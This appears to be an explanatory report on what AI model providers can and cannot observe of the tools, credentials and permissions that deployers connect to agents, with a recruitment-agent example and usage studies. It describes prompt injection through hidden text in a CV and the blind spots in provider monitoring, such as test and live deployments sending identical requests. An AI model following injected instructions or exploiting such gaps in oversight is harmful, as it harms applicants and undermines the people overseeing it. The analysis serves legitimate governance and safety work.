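# What AI model providers can and cannot see of the tools and accounts that deployers connect to agents

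## Model providers, deployers and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is software in which an AI model works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop. Companies use agents to answer customers, issue refunds, write and test code, process invoices and screen job applications. Most of these companies did not train the model inside their agent. A small number of firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models and offer access to them over the internet. Their customers connect the models to their own mailboxes, databases and payment services. The firm that trained a model knows much more about the model than about what a customer has connected to it, but under EU law, the firm is expected to assess and monitor the risks of its most capable models.

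### The agent loop

A language model by itself produces text. It can list the steps of a job, but a person then has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Agent software takes over that work. It sends the model the user's goal and a list of available tools, such as a database query or a calendar function. When the task needs a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and inputs, such as "search" and the words to search for. The software, not the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another tool call or a final answer.

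Anthropic, which trains the Claude models, describes this cycle as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until the agent finishes the task or needs a person's input. In its example, an employee asks an agent to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim through the company's expense system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then use what it finds to continue.

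Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule that a person must confirm every expense claim. The tools are the services the agent can use, and the environment is where it runs, including the files, websites and systems it can reach. An agent on a laptop inside a company network has access to different data from the same agent on a personal phone, and its errors have different consequences. Model providers sell finished agents with their own harness, but a customer that uses the model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) can write all the surrounding software itself.

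### What a deployer configures

An agent's deployer, the organisation that puts it to work, decides which outside systems the agent connects to, what its credentials allow it to do there, and how much it may do without asking. If the deployer bought a finished agent, the seller may have already made some of these choices.

An integration is a connection between an agent and an outside system. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists typical integrations for nine common types of agent. A customer-service agent connects to customer records, a ticketing system and a payment gateway, while an accounting agent connects to accounting software and a bank. Integrations set the outer limit of what an agent can affect, so an agent that is not connected to a bank cannot pay an invoice, however capable its model is.

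To use an integration, the agent's software needs a credential (a key, token or account) to sign in. Each credential has a permission scope, the list of actions it allows. An assistant that sorts and summarises email needs permission to read messages, as Nannini and colleagues note, but not to send or delete them. The connected system enforces the scope, so if the token allows only reading, the mail server refuses to delete a message whatever the model outputs. An instruction in the harness not to delete anything gives weaker protection, because it works only if the model follows it.

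Autonomy settings determine which actions need a person's approval and how long the agent may run unattended. In Anthropic's own apps, users can mark each action as always allowed, subject to approval, or blocked. For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. A task with dozens of steps produces dozens of approval prompts, and Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its coding product therefore offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can still interrupt later.

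The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sets out a scale for these choices, based on the user's role. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who does the planning and asks the agent for help. At higher levels the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant, then an approver, and finally an observer. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from the model's capability and the reach of the tools. An agent with only a calculator can run all day without supervision, while an agent with many powerful tools can stop for feedback before every step. A list of an agent's integrations is therefore not enough to assess its risk, and neither is its model's score on a capability test.

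### The Model Context Protocol

Developers once had to write a separate connector for each pairing of an agent and a service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 and later gave to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, replaces those connectors with a common format. The owner of a service runs an MCP server, a program that offers the service's functions as tools. The agent's application contains an MCP client, which can request a list of the server's tools, pass it to the model and send the model's tool calls back to the server. Any application with a client can work with any compatible server, so a developer who wants to add a tool often needs only an address and a credential. By July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, though that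 figure measures developers' activity rather than the number of agents in use. Claude's directory lists more than 950 servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). An administrator can now add a connector in a few minutes from a settings page, and a feature described in the same post lets them authorise it once for a whole organisation, after which employees get access at their first login.

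### Model provider, system provider and deployer

The usual names for the companies involved come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. *Article 3* of the Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. This definition covers both model providers, which train a model and offer it to others, and system providers, which build a product or an agent on a model and offer it, or put it into service, under their own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

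The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) define "authority" here as responsibility for the decision to deploy the system and for how it is actually used. On that reading, the deployer of recruitment software is the employer rather than the individual recruiters who work under its instructions.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In its FAQ, the European Commission explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually count as an AI system because it has some form of interface. When a company builds an agent on another company's model, the law therefore regulates both the model and the system around it, and different companies may be responsible for each.

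One company can also hold several roles. OpenAI is the model provider for GPT and the system provider for ChatGPT, while Microsoft has offered Copilot as a system built on OpenAI's model. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) uses this pair to show that a system provider may lack full information about a model it did not train. OpenAI may likewise lack full information about Copilot, which it did not build. A cloud company may stand between the model provider and the system provider, hosting the model and holding the contract with the customer, who may then have no direct contract with the model's developer.

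A company can also be both the system provider and the deployer. Under Article 3, "putting into service" includes supply for a company's own use, so a company that builds an agent under its own name for its own staff has both roles. Connecting tools to a model does not make the company the model's provider. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model itself, and its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Each role carries different duties, and a change in a system's purpose can move a company from one role to another.

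### A recruitment agent

A hypothetical firm wants help with its hiring. It pays for access to a model through an API, writes the surrounding software, and connects the resulting agent to its applicant database, calendar and email. The firm is both the system provider and the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the model provider. Nannini and colleagues include recruitment agents like this one among their common types of agent, with tasks such as screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews and drafting rejection emails. The AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use.

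At launch, the agent's database credential allows it to read applicants' records but not change them, and a recruiter approves every rejection email. Some months later, with applications piling up and few complaints about the drafts, the firm gives the agent write access to the database and switches off approval for rejection emails.

| Setting | At launch | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Integrations | Applicant database, calendar, email | The same |
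| Permission scope in the database | Read records | Read and change records |
| Rejection emails | A recruiter approves each one | The software sends them without approval |

Suppose the model misreads a CV and ranks a well-qualified applicant near the bottom. At launch, the recruiter who opens the resulting draft email has a chance to notice the error, though some recruiters will click through a long queue without reading. After the change, the agent marks the applicant as rejected and sends the email. Nobody at the firm has to look at the application, and the applicant has no obvious way of knowing if nobody did.

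The change also affects what an attacker can do. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will process, in this case perhaps a line of white text in a CV. If the model follows the hidden line, the agent at launch may produce a flattering ranking or an odd draft, but the database will reject any attempt to alter a record. With write access, the same line could lead the agent to change other applicants' records. Anthropic says that an attacker who gains access can do more when the agent has more tools, and it urges customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they grant. Because Anthropic sells models, it has an interest in stressing its customers' share of the responsibility. The recruitment example still supports the point, because the model is the same in both columns of the table.

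Nannini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the legal side. They argue that how an agent is regulated depends on the field it operates in, the kind of outside actions it takes and the people whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design, since most agents share the same one. An agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes can run on the same model with the same kind of software, but only the CV agent falls under the Act's high-risk rules.

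Before release, a model provider can use sample tools in a simulated office to test how often the model misreads a document, how well it resists hidden instructions, and whether it stops to ask when a request is unclear. But how much harm a failure does depends on choices the provider did not make. The recruitment firm chose the database, the scope of the credential and the point at which a person has to approve. Even companies that build general-purpose agent platforms, which are closer to the final use, often cannot predict at the design stage what customers will do with those platforms. Nannini and colleagues advise such companies either to exclude sensitive uses, by contract and by technical means, or to design for the most demanding use they can foresee. Either course would be expensive for a model provider that wants its model to be useful to almost everyone.

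The configuration also changes after launch. The recruitment firm changed a permission in its database and a setting in its own software, and neither change required a new model. Other changes can come from outside the firm. The operator of an MCP server can add or alter a tool, so the list of tools that a client fetched last week may be out of date. Under the Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), each list includes how long the client may treat it as fresh, and clients can subscribe to notices of changes. If the supplier of the firm's calendar added a tool for cancelling interviews, the recruitment agent could gain access to it without any decision by the firm, unless the firm's credential or list of permitted tools ruled it out.

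Some connections form only while the agent is working. Agents commonly call search engines and other web services during a task, and the results influence what they do next. Schnurr points out that the operator of such a service may not know that a high-risk system is using it. The firm that built the recruitment agent could list every integration it set up on the first day, but not every website from which the agent will take information about an applicant.

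## What a provider can see when an agent uses a tool

When a company uses a model through an ordinary API, the provider receives the input text and generates the output text. For an agent, that text includes the instructions, the list of tools, every tool call and most of the results. The customer's software carries out the actions, and the provider learns of them only from what that software sends back.

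### The path of one tool call

Suppose the recruitment firm's agent is screening applications for a warehouse job. Its software gives the model three tools, which fetch an application, set its status and send an email. A recruiter asks the agent to screen application 4127.

The software first sends the provider a request containing the system prompt (the standing instructions the firm wrote for the agent), the recruiter's message and the list of tools. In Anthropic's API, the tools have their own field, according to Anthropic's *Define tools*. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the inputs the tool accepts. The request also includes the firm's key for the model API, so the provider knows whose account to bill.

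The system prompt probably mentions job applicants, and a tool for setting an application's status suggests to the provider that the agent can change records. But the firm's developer chose what the tool's description says. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives only the schema of a customer's tool and the result that the customer's software returns, never the code behind the tool. The same description could fit a tool that writes to the live database, to last month's copy of it, or to a text file.

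The model's first tool call fetches the application, and the software returns the CV. The model then outputs a second call, which names the status tool and gives two inputs, the number 4127 and the word "rejected". The provider has the exact call, because its own computers generated it, and the CV, because the model had to process it. If the job requires a forklift licence and the CV lists one, an automated check at the provider could in principle detect the mistake. The check could not establish whether the rejection went ahead, because the firm's software can run, alter, hold or discard the call.

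The next step takes place entirely on the firm's side. The software may check the call against a list of permitted actions, or show it to a recruiter who clicks "approve". It then signs in to the database with the firm's credential. The provider normally doesn't receive the credential, its permission scope, or any record of the check or approval. A credential can accidentally reach the provider as part of the text, for example when a developer pastes a database password into the system prompt or a coding agent opens a settings file containing a key, but a password doesn't show what the account is allowed to do.

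To continue the loop, the software sends the provider a new request containing the original messages, the model's response and the result of the tool call, for example "status updated". The provider receives whatever the software enters as the result, which could be the database's reply, a shortened version of it, or a preset confirmation from a test program that never contacted a database.

A provider can detect a recruiter's refusal more easily than an approval. If the recruiter refuses the change, the software usually reports this to the model so that it can try something else, and the provider receives the report too. If the recruiter approves, the result may be the same "status updated" that an unattended agent would produce. A ten-minute gap between two requests might mean that someone was reading the CV carefully or was away. The provider may also never receive a result, because if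 the rejection email is the last step of the job, the software can send it without going back to the model.

Anthropic studied traffic on its own API in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The company reports that it cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude orders go through, and that a human may later review the work of an agent that seems to act alone.

The provider sees more when it runs the tool itself. Anthropic does this for web search, web page retrieval and code execution, and a single request can trigger several searches on Anthropic's servers before a response comes back. For a few other tools, such as one that runs shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system), Anthropic writes the schema but the customer's software carries out the call. The provider then knows what the tool is for, but not what it can do in a given deployment, because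 a shell command can do whatever the account running it can do. Anthropic says the vast majority of tool use involves tools that customers define and run themselves.

### Why separate requests do not form a session

A session is all the model requests and tool calls that belong to one piece of agent work. An ordinary model API does not carry the conversation over from one request to the next, so the software has to send the earlier messages again each time. If the provider keeps the requests, it can often tell that two belong to the same session, because the second begins with the text of the first.

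A provider can't reliably use matching opening text to tell which requests come from the same agent. Software often summarises a long history to save money, so the next request begins with different text. It may also start a new conversation for each part of a job, or send some parts to another company's model. Several agents may also share one API key and system prompt.

Suppose the recruitment firm screens sixty applications overnight. Its software might open a short conversation for each CV and another to write the rejection emails. An ordinary program with no AI might then update the database in the morning. The provider would receive sixty-one conversations, mixed in with whatever else the firm's account sent that night, and they need not contain anything that identifies them as one job. Anthropic says it cannot reliably group independent API requests into sessions, so its study examined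 tool calls one at a time.

Some harms are hard to recognise from a single request. If an agent screened sixty applicants and rejected every one with a career break, the provider would have reason to look at the agent's instructions, but it could learn very little from just one of those rejections. An agent might also read a confidential record in one conversation and email its contents to an outside address in the next, and each call could look routine on its own.

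The customer's software could link the requests in a job by attaching the same identifier to each one. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also describes message threads, a feature in which Anthropic's servers hold a conversation in memory and delete it within an hour of its last use. A thread connects the requests within one conversation, but it would not connect the sixty-one conversations of the overnight screening to one another.

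### Two deployments with identical requests

The firm might run its recruitment agent in two places. The test deployment signs in to a copy of the applicant database with a read-only account. When the model outputs a call to change a record or send an email, the firm's software returns "status updated" or "email sent" without doing either. Developers use such stand-ins to test an agent without affecting anyone. The live deployment has write access to the real records, and no recruiter approves its actions.

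Both deployments use the same system prompt and tool descriptions. The copy of the database contains the same applications, and the stand-ins return the same wording as the real systems. The model's outputs may vary slightly between runs, but the variation cannot depend on which deployment is live, because the model receives the same text from both.

If the model misreads a CV in the live deployment, an applicant loses a chance at a job, whereas the same mistake in the test deployment puts a wrong entry in a test log and perhaps lets the firm fix the instructions. A prompt injection hidden in a CV could alter other applicants' records only in the live deployment.

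An assessment that uses only the provider's observations is a rule for turning those observations into a rating. If the observations are the same, the rating is the same. Let *O*(*c*) be what the provider observes of a configuration *c*, let *H*(*c*) be the harm that a failure there could cause, and let *R* be the rating rule. Then:

if *O*(test) = *O*(live), then *R*(*O*(test)) = *R*(*O*(live)), however far apart *H*(test) and *H*(live) are.

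A better classifier can extract more information from the text, but no classifier can detect a difference that the text does not contain.

Whatever single harm rating the provider gives the test and live deployments, the larger of the two errors is at least half the difference in harm between them. If the harm is 0 for the test deployment and 100 for the live one, a rating of 50 is wrong by 50 for both. A rating of 80 is wrong by only 20 for the live deployment but by 80 for the test.

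If the provider knew that one in four deployments like these was live, it could put the expected harm of each at 25. That figure could help it decide how much to spend on defences against prompt injection across all customers, but it would be 25 too high for the deployment that isn't live and 75 too low for the one that is. Examining the requests would not improve the estimate, because either deployment is equally likely to send them.

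A provider could treat every deployment as live, for example by training the model to request confirmation before any action that looks irreversible. This protects applicants without anyone having to find out which database is real, and it is probably the best answer where the precaution causes little disruption. It works less well when the precaution means blocking requests or suspending accounts, because the provider would then obstruct developers who are testing their agents safely. It also relies on the model to recognise the dangerous action, and a model that has misread a CV may not flag the resulting rejection for review.

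### What can tell the two apart

The argument applies only when the observations are the same, and in practice they often differ. Developers write tool descriptions to help the model use tools correctly, and one such as "updates the live applicant database; changes take effect immediately" reveals the scope. The system prompt may mention a test environment. The test data may consist of twelve applicants with the same phone number. If the firm passes on the read-only account's real errors instead of canned confirmations, the provider will receive "permission denied" when the agent first tries to change a record.

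Watching an agent for longer can also help a provider tell a real tool from a simulated one. If the agent rejects an application and later fetches it again, a crude simulation may still return the old status. If the agent reads the firm's inbox, it may find a puzzled reply from a rejected applicant, which is fairly good evidence that the rejection email was sent. But the reply may arrive days later in a different session, and the provider would have to connect the two sessions. Careful test designers will also simulate status changes and replies, because a more realistic environment makes for a better test.

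These clues differ in how much they prove. If a real database refuses a change, the provider learns that one credential could not perform one action at that moment, though the customer could widen its permissions later. A success message is much weaker evidence, because a simulated database can return it too. The customer writes the tool descriptions and system prompts, which may be out of date or untrue. Someone using a model to steal data has a reason to describe the target as a test system. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its API traffic were evaluations, but this is a judgement from context, since it cannot see the connected systems.

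The provider can also ask the customer what the agent can reach. The answer would come from outside the traffic, so the argument about identical requests would not apply to it. But it would describe the deployment only as it was on the day the customer answered. The recruitment firm widened its agent's permissions some months after launch, so an answer given at launch would have become outdated.

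### Visibility by access route

A provider sees more than it does through its ordinary API when it also runs the agent or its connections, and less when another company runs the model. The table compares the main ways to get access to a model. Most of the examples are Anthropic's because it sells access in nearly all of these ways. "Credential" means the key or token for the connected system, not the key for the model.

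| Access route | Prompts, tool calls and results | Credential | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's own product | Yes | Often, for connectors; not necessarily for accounts on the customer's machines | Yes |
| API, with tools that the customer runs | Yes, as the customer's software reports them | No | No reliable link |
| API, with a connector that the provider runs | Yes, including the connected server's own reply | Yes, but not necessarily its scope | No reliable link |
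| Agent that the provider hosts | Yes | Yes, for connectors that use the provider's vault | Yes |
| Agent that the provider hosts, with tools on the customer's machines | Yes, as the customer's software reports them | Not for tools that sign in from those machines | Yes |
| Agent that the customer hosts on the provider's software, with direct access to the provider's model | Yes | No | Identifiers, but not the stored history |
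| Cloud service where the provider handles the data | As for the provider's API | As for the provider's API | As for the provider's API |
| Cloud service where the cloud company handles the data | Generally no | No | No |
| Downloadable weights | No | No | No |

**The provider's own products.** Anthropic wrote the software around the model in Claude Code, its coding agent, so it can follow a task from start to finish and measure how often users approve actions automatically. In its apps, Anthropic also handles many of the credentials. Users can sign in to a connected service with their own accounts, or an organisation's owner can enter a key once, which Anthropic then sends with every call to that service. A company can run Claude Code sessions on its own machines, with its own credentials for its code repository, but Anthropic still receives the stream of session events.

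An API customer can ask Anthropic to connect directly to an MCP server on the internet, with an access token that the customer supplies. In the recruitment example, the firm's software would then no longer stand between the model and the connected service, so it could not replace the service's reply with a canned confirmation. But the server may itself be a test system, and Anthropic cannot tell what many access tokens permit, because only the server can look up their permissions.

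**Agents that the provider hosts.** Anthropic's Managed Agents service runs the agent loop for the customer. The customer defines the agent's model, system prompt, tools and MCP servers, and the service keeps each session's history, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the session as a log of every model call, tool call and result, from which a whole run can be reconstructed. OpenAI has a comparable service for cloud agents, with a managed version of the harness from its Codex coding agent, according to OpenAI's *Agents API*.

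On this route, the provider has in one place the information that the ordinary API leaves scattered. If the recruitment firm used it for both deployments, Anthropic could find the address of each applicant database in the agent's settings. It could also group the sixty-one overnight conversations to the extent that the firm ran them as one session. It still might not know what the firm's token allowed, or whether a recruiter reviewed the rejections the next day.

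In May 2026, Anthropic began letting customers supply their own sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent runs commands and edits files (Anthropic, *New in Claude Managed Agents*). Anthropic continues to run the agent loop. A program on the customer's machines collects each tool call, runs it and posts the result back, so Anthropic still receives the tool inputs and outputs (Anthropic, *Self-hosted sandboxes*).

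Anthropic therefore keeps the session but cannot see the tools run. According to its *Security model*, Anthropic does not inspect the software in the customer's sandbox, and the tools run there with whatever permissions the customer's process has. The customer's firewall decides which outside systems the sandbox can reach. Anthropic can detect unusual patterns in the use of the key that connects the sandbox to its service, but it cannot know that someone has stolen the key.

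**Customer-hosted agents.** A further option entered private beta on November 12, 2026. The customer can run the whole service, including the harness, sandboxes, credentials and session history, in its own cloud or data centre, according to Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026). It also chooses whether model requests go to Anthropic or to a cloud company. Anthropic has no remote access to the customer's server or logs, according to KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026), a German trade report on the launch.

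The model stays where it was, so each request to it still sends the conversation so far, including tool inputs and outputs, to whichever company runs it. Vonk (2026) points out in *Self-hosted Managed Agents* that this includes the contents of files the agent reads and the pages it fetches, which means that much more than the user's question leaves the customer's network. If the requests go directly to Anthropic, its safety classifiers can still decline them, and by default another Claude model may then answer.

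Requests that go directly to Anthropic also carry separate identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment. The customer cannot switch them off, but the software does not send them when a cloud company supplies the model. Vonk took these details from Anthropic's documentation and did not test the software's traffic. If the documentation is accurate, Anthropic can group the requests of a self-hosted agent more reliably than those of an agent built from scratch on the ordinary API, even though the customer holds the session history in both cases.

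In the two-deployment example, if the firm set up its test and live deployments as separate environments, their requests would carry different identifiers, and Anthropic could tell that there were two environments. But the identifiers contain no names or descriptions, so Anthropic could not use them to work out which environment was live, and it would have no better reason than before to rate one as more dangerous. The argument fails only if the observations differ in a way that is evidence about the possible harm.

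With self-hosting, the customer gains the view of tool use that Anthropic gives up. *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the service logs every tool call and its result, and that security teams can send this log to the monitoring tools they already use. The customer also takes over spotting unusual use, which KIberblick notes was previously Anthropic's job. A large bank may well do this better than Anthropic could, because it knows what its own accounts are for, but a firm that chose self-hosting mainly for privacy compliance may not have anyone to read the log.

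Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude, and who receives the data depends on the specific service. Anthropic is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for Claude Platform on AWS, while Amazon is the processor for Amazon Bedrock. Google Cloud likewise has one version that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. Anthropic says it is the processor for Claude in Microsoft's Foundry service. A firm could remove its recruitment agent's traffic from Anthropic's view by moving the agent from Claude Platform on AWS to Bedrock, without changing the model or the tools.

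Under Bedrock's default setting, Amazon may keep data to prevent abuse, but the model's provider does not receive it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. In June 2026, however, Anthropic required Bedrock customers using its most capable models to share their prompts and outputs with it, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*. Anthropic's current rules still require 30 days' retention for these models, but the data stays with Amazon or Google when customers use the models through those companies' services, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*.

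On those services, the cloud company has the role that the provider has on an ordinary API. It receives the tool calls and results, but it cannot determine from the calls alone what the customer's credentials allow. It may know more from other sources, because many customers keep their databases and staff accounts in the same cloud. Amazon, for example, could be running both the model that outputs "rejected" and the database that stores the word, though its staff may not compare the two and the customer's contracts may not let them.

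Some developers publish their models' weights, the numerical values learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. The developer receives no prompts, tool calls or results from these copies. If a customer rents such a model from a hosting company, the hosting company receives the requests instead. The developer may be able to count downloads, but one download can serve many agents or none. A recruitment firm could use an agent built on such a model to screen applicants for years without the developer learning that the agent existed.

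## What usage data and incidents show about the gap

Much of the public evidence on what customers do with agents comes from model providers' own records. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of nearly a million tool calls from its public API and of whole sessions from its coding agent, Claude Code. Most of the calls looked low-risk, and most seemed to have a person involved. But in two large thefts, in 2025 and 2026, attackers used credentials and company systems that such a study does not cover. In a third incident, Anthropic took two months to detect and report an error in a system it ran itself.

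### The February 2026 study

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Claude received each call with its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far. A risk score of 1 meant an error would have no consequences, and a 10 meant it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score meant the agent seemed to be following explicit instructions, and a high one meant it seemed to be working independently. Claude also judged whether a person was involved, whether the agent had some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and whether the action could be undone.

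Anthropic also counted how many Claude Code sessions ran with approval switched off altogether.

| Measure | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from agents with at least one apparent safeguard | API | 80% |
| Calls with apparent human involvement | API | 73% |
| The same, on the simplest tasks | API | 87% |
| The same, on highly complex tasks | API | 67% |
| Calls that appeared irreversible | API | 0.8% |
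| Sessions with full auto-approval, newer users (under 50 sessions) | Claude Code | About 20% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with about 750 sessions | Claude Code | Over 40% |

The 0.8% comes to about 8,000 calls in the sample, for actions such as sending an email to a customer. Because one job can take dozens of calls, a tiny share of calls could still affect a large share of jobs. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action with probability 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. This figure is an illustration rather than an estimate for any actual agent, because some agents send email all day and others never do.

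Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that make many calls. A coding agent that edits a file 200 times is far more likely to appear in the sample than a recruitment agent that rejects an applicant in three calls. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sampled calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The averages therefore describe coding much better than hiring or medicine.

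Human involvement was lower on complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. In Claude Code, experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users may also take on harder work that needs more correction. Some of the rise in auto-approval may also come from people changing a default setting that didn't suit them.

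Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns, in which Claude works unattended, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. When Claude stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to ask for missing credentials, tokens or access. Anthropic can therefore count how often an agent in its own product lacks the access it needs. But when a customer runs an agent through the API, the customer's software may fetch a missing key without the model ever mentioning it.

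### How staff study traffic without reading it

Anthropic's researchers did not read the customers' conversations. The company has a tool for studying usage in aggregate, now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool under its original name.

In its standard form, the tool first has Claude read each conversation and answer questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, while leaving out private details. For the recruitment firm, an answer might be "screening applications for a warehouse job", with no names. Software then converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar answers have similar numbers, and uses the numbers to group the answers. It discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. Claude writes a title and a summary for each remaining group, again without private details, and a final automated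 check removes any group whose summary still contains them. Staff see the titles, summaries and counts. The February study analyzed tool calls instead of conversations, and its minimums applied to the number of distinct calls and customers.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool's sorting on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% of them in the right category. They use several layers of privacy protection but offer no mathematical guarantee. Using a local copy of the tool, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that its summaries can still leak private facts about a person.

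Wrong labels are hard to catch because nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic acknowledged this in August 2026, after letting three outside research groups design studies with the tool. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question requires Claude to find a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however small. The summaries also sometimes overstate safety issues. For the February study, Anthropic reduced the risk of wrong labels by letting Claude answer "not inferable", and it checked the labels against internal data where it could.

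### Limits of the February figures

Anthropic describes its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. An agent's conversation often contains text by a person who isn't supervising the agent, such as a customer's message that it is checking for abuse. When Anthropic checked a selection of labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none, so the errors mostly push the estimate up. If 73% is too high, then at least 27% of the calls, or about 270,000 in the sample, had no person visibly involved.

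The 73% is an upper bound only on the human involvement that shows up in the conversation. The recruitment firm's software need not tell the model when a recruiter approves a decision, so Claude could find no human involvement even where a person had checked every decision. The true share of calls that someone reviews could be higher or lower than 73%.

A person can also be involved without having much influence. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The analysts chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time. That option was chosen at random, so they weren't simply agreeing with a better recommendation. Each analyst would probably have counted as a human in the loop in the February data.

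The study's groups leave out unusual uses. If only two hospitals used Claude to adjust infusion pumps, they would probably fall below the minimum number of customers for a group, and that use would not appear in the results. This is hard to fix because the same minimum keeps outsiders from identifying the hospitals. In the August programme, outside testers linked one group to a popular open-source project, though not to any person. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future studies, which would protect customers better but leave out more rare uses.

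Anthropic's inability to tell real trades from simulated ones also affects its risk scores. Calls in which agents independently traded cryptocurrency for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. A risk score of 2.2 seems sensible for a student's practice account and much too low for a live account holding a company's reserves, but both accounts would get that score if their requests looked alike. The highest-risk group, which averaged 6.0, involved code for stealing access keys that was disguised as ordinary development work. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests, so the top of its ranking may consist largely of tests, while some real dangers rank in the middle.

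Anthropic's later studies don't fill these gaps because they cover the company's own products, where it could already see the most. One covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The August programme gave each outside group results from roughly 250,000 conversations, none of them from Team, Enterprise or API customers.

### Counts from outside the providers

Researchers without access to a provider's traffic can study the tools instead. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein used a Claude model to sort them into tools that read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Tools that act rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period, mostly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or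 a computer.

"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers. A downloaded server may never have been called. The figures also leave out servers that companies host remotely and the ready-made connectors in chat apps, so they may mostly show what developers are trying out. Software tools made up 90% of downloads, far more than software engineering's share of Anthropic's tool calls. The recruitment firm's private database tool would not be in the data.

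Anthropic could count the actions that agents requested but couldn't see their effects. Stein counted the actions that tools make possible, without data on what agents requested. Neither had the permission scopes. A tool for sending payments looks the same in Stein's data whether the account behind it holds ten pounds or ten million. Stein's method can still give early warning, because public tools often appear before the big providers' own versions. For example, an unofficial Google Calendar server was on GitHub by December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered built-in calendar tools. Stein also tracked tools for financial transactions in a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, who could watch for new kinds of payment tool without seeing anyone's prompts.

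*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines what the makers of 30 prominent agents disclose. The researchers searched public documents for 45 facts about each agent, such as its tools, approval rules and safety tests, and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four of the 30 companies gave substantive comments. For the eight facts about safety and social impact, the researchers found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases. The gaps were largest for agents that businesses configure for their own work, where 66% of the entries were empty. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, but customers can't rely on unpublished tests when choosing an agent.

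The Index also shows that knowledge of one agent can be split among several companies. Nearly all 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and nine let the customer choose among providers, so records of one agent's work may be spread across several providers. HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but an agent that starts automatically, for example when a customer record changes, can run without it. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product of the platform and the business. The business can't inspect the model, and the platform can't anticipate every way the agent will be used.

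### Salesloft Drift: stolen tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. It connects to other systems, including customer records stored in Salesforce. For each connection, Drift's maker, Salesloft, held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one application access another without a password.

Between March and June 2025, intruders got into Salesloft's development platform and stole tokens for Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services, according to the law firm McDermott's alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. From August 8 until at least August 18, they used the tokens to copy data from Salesloft customers' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

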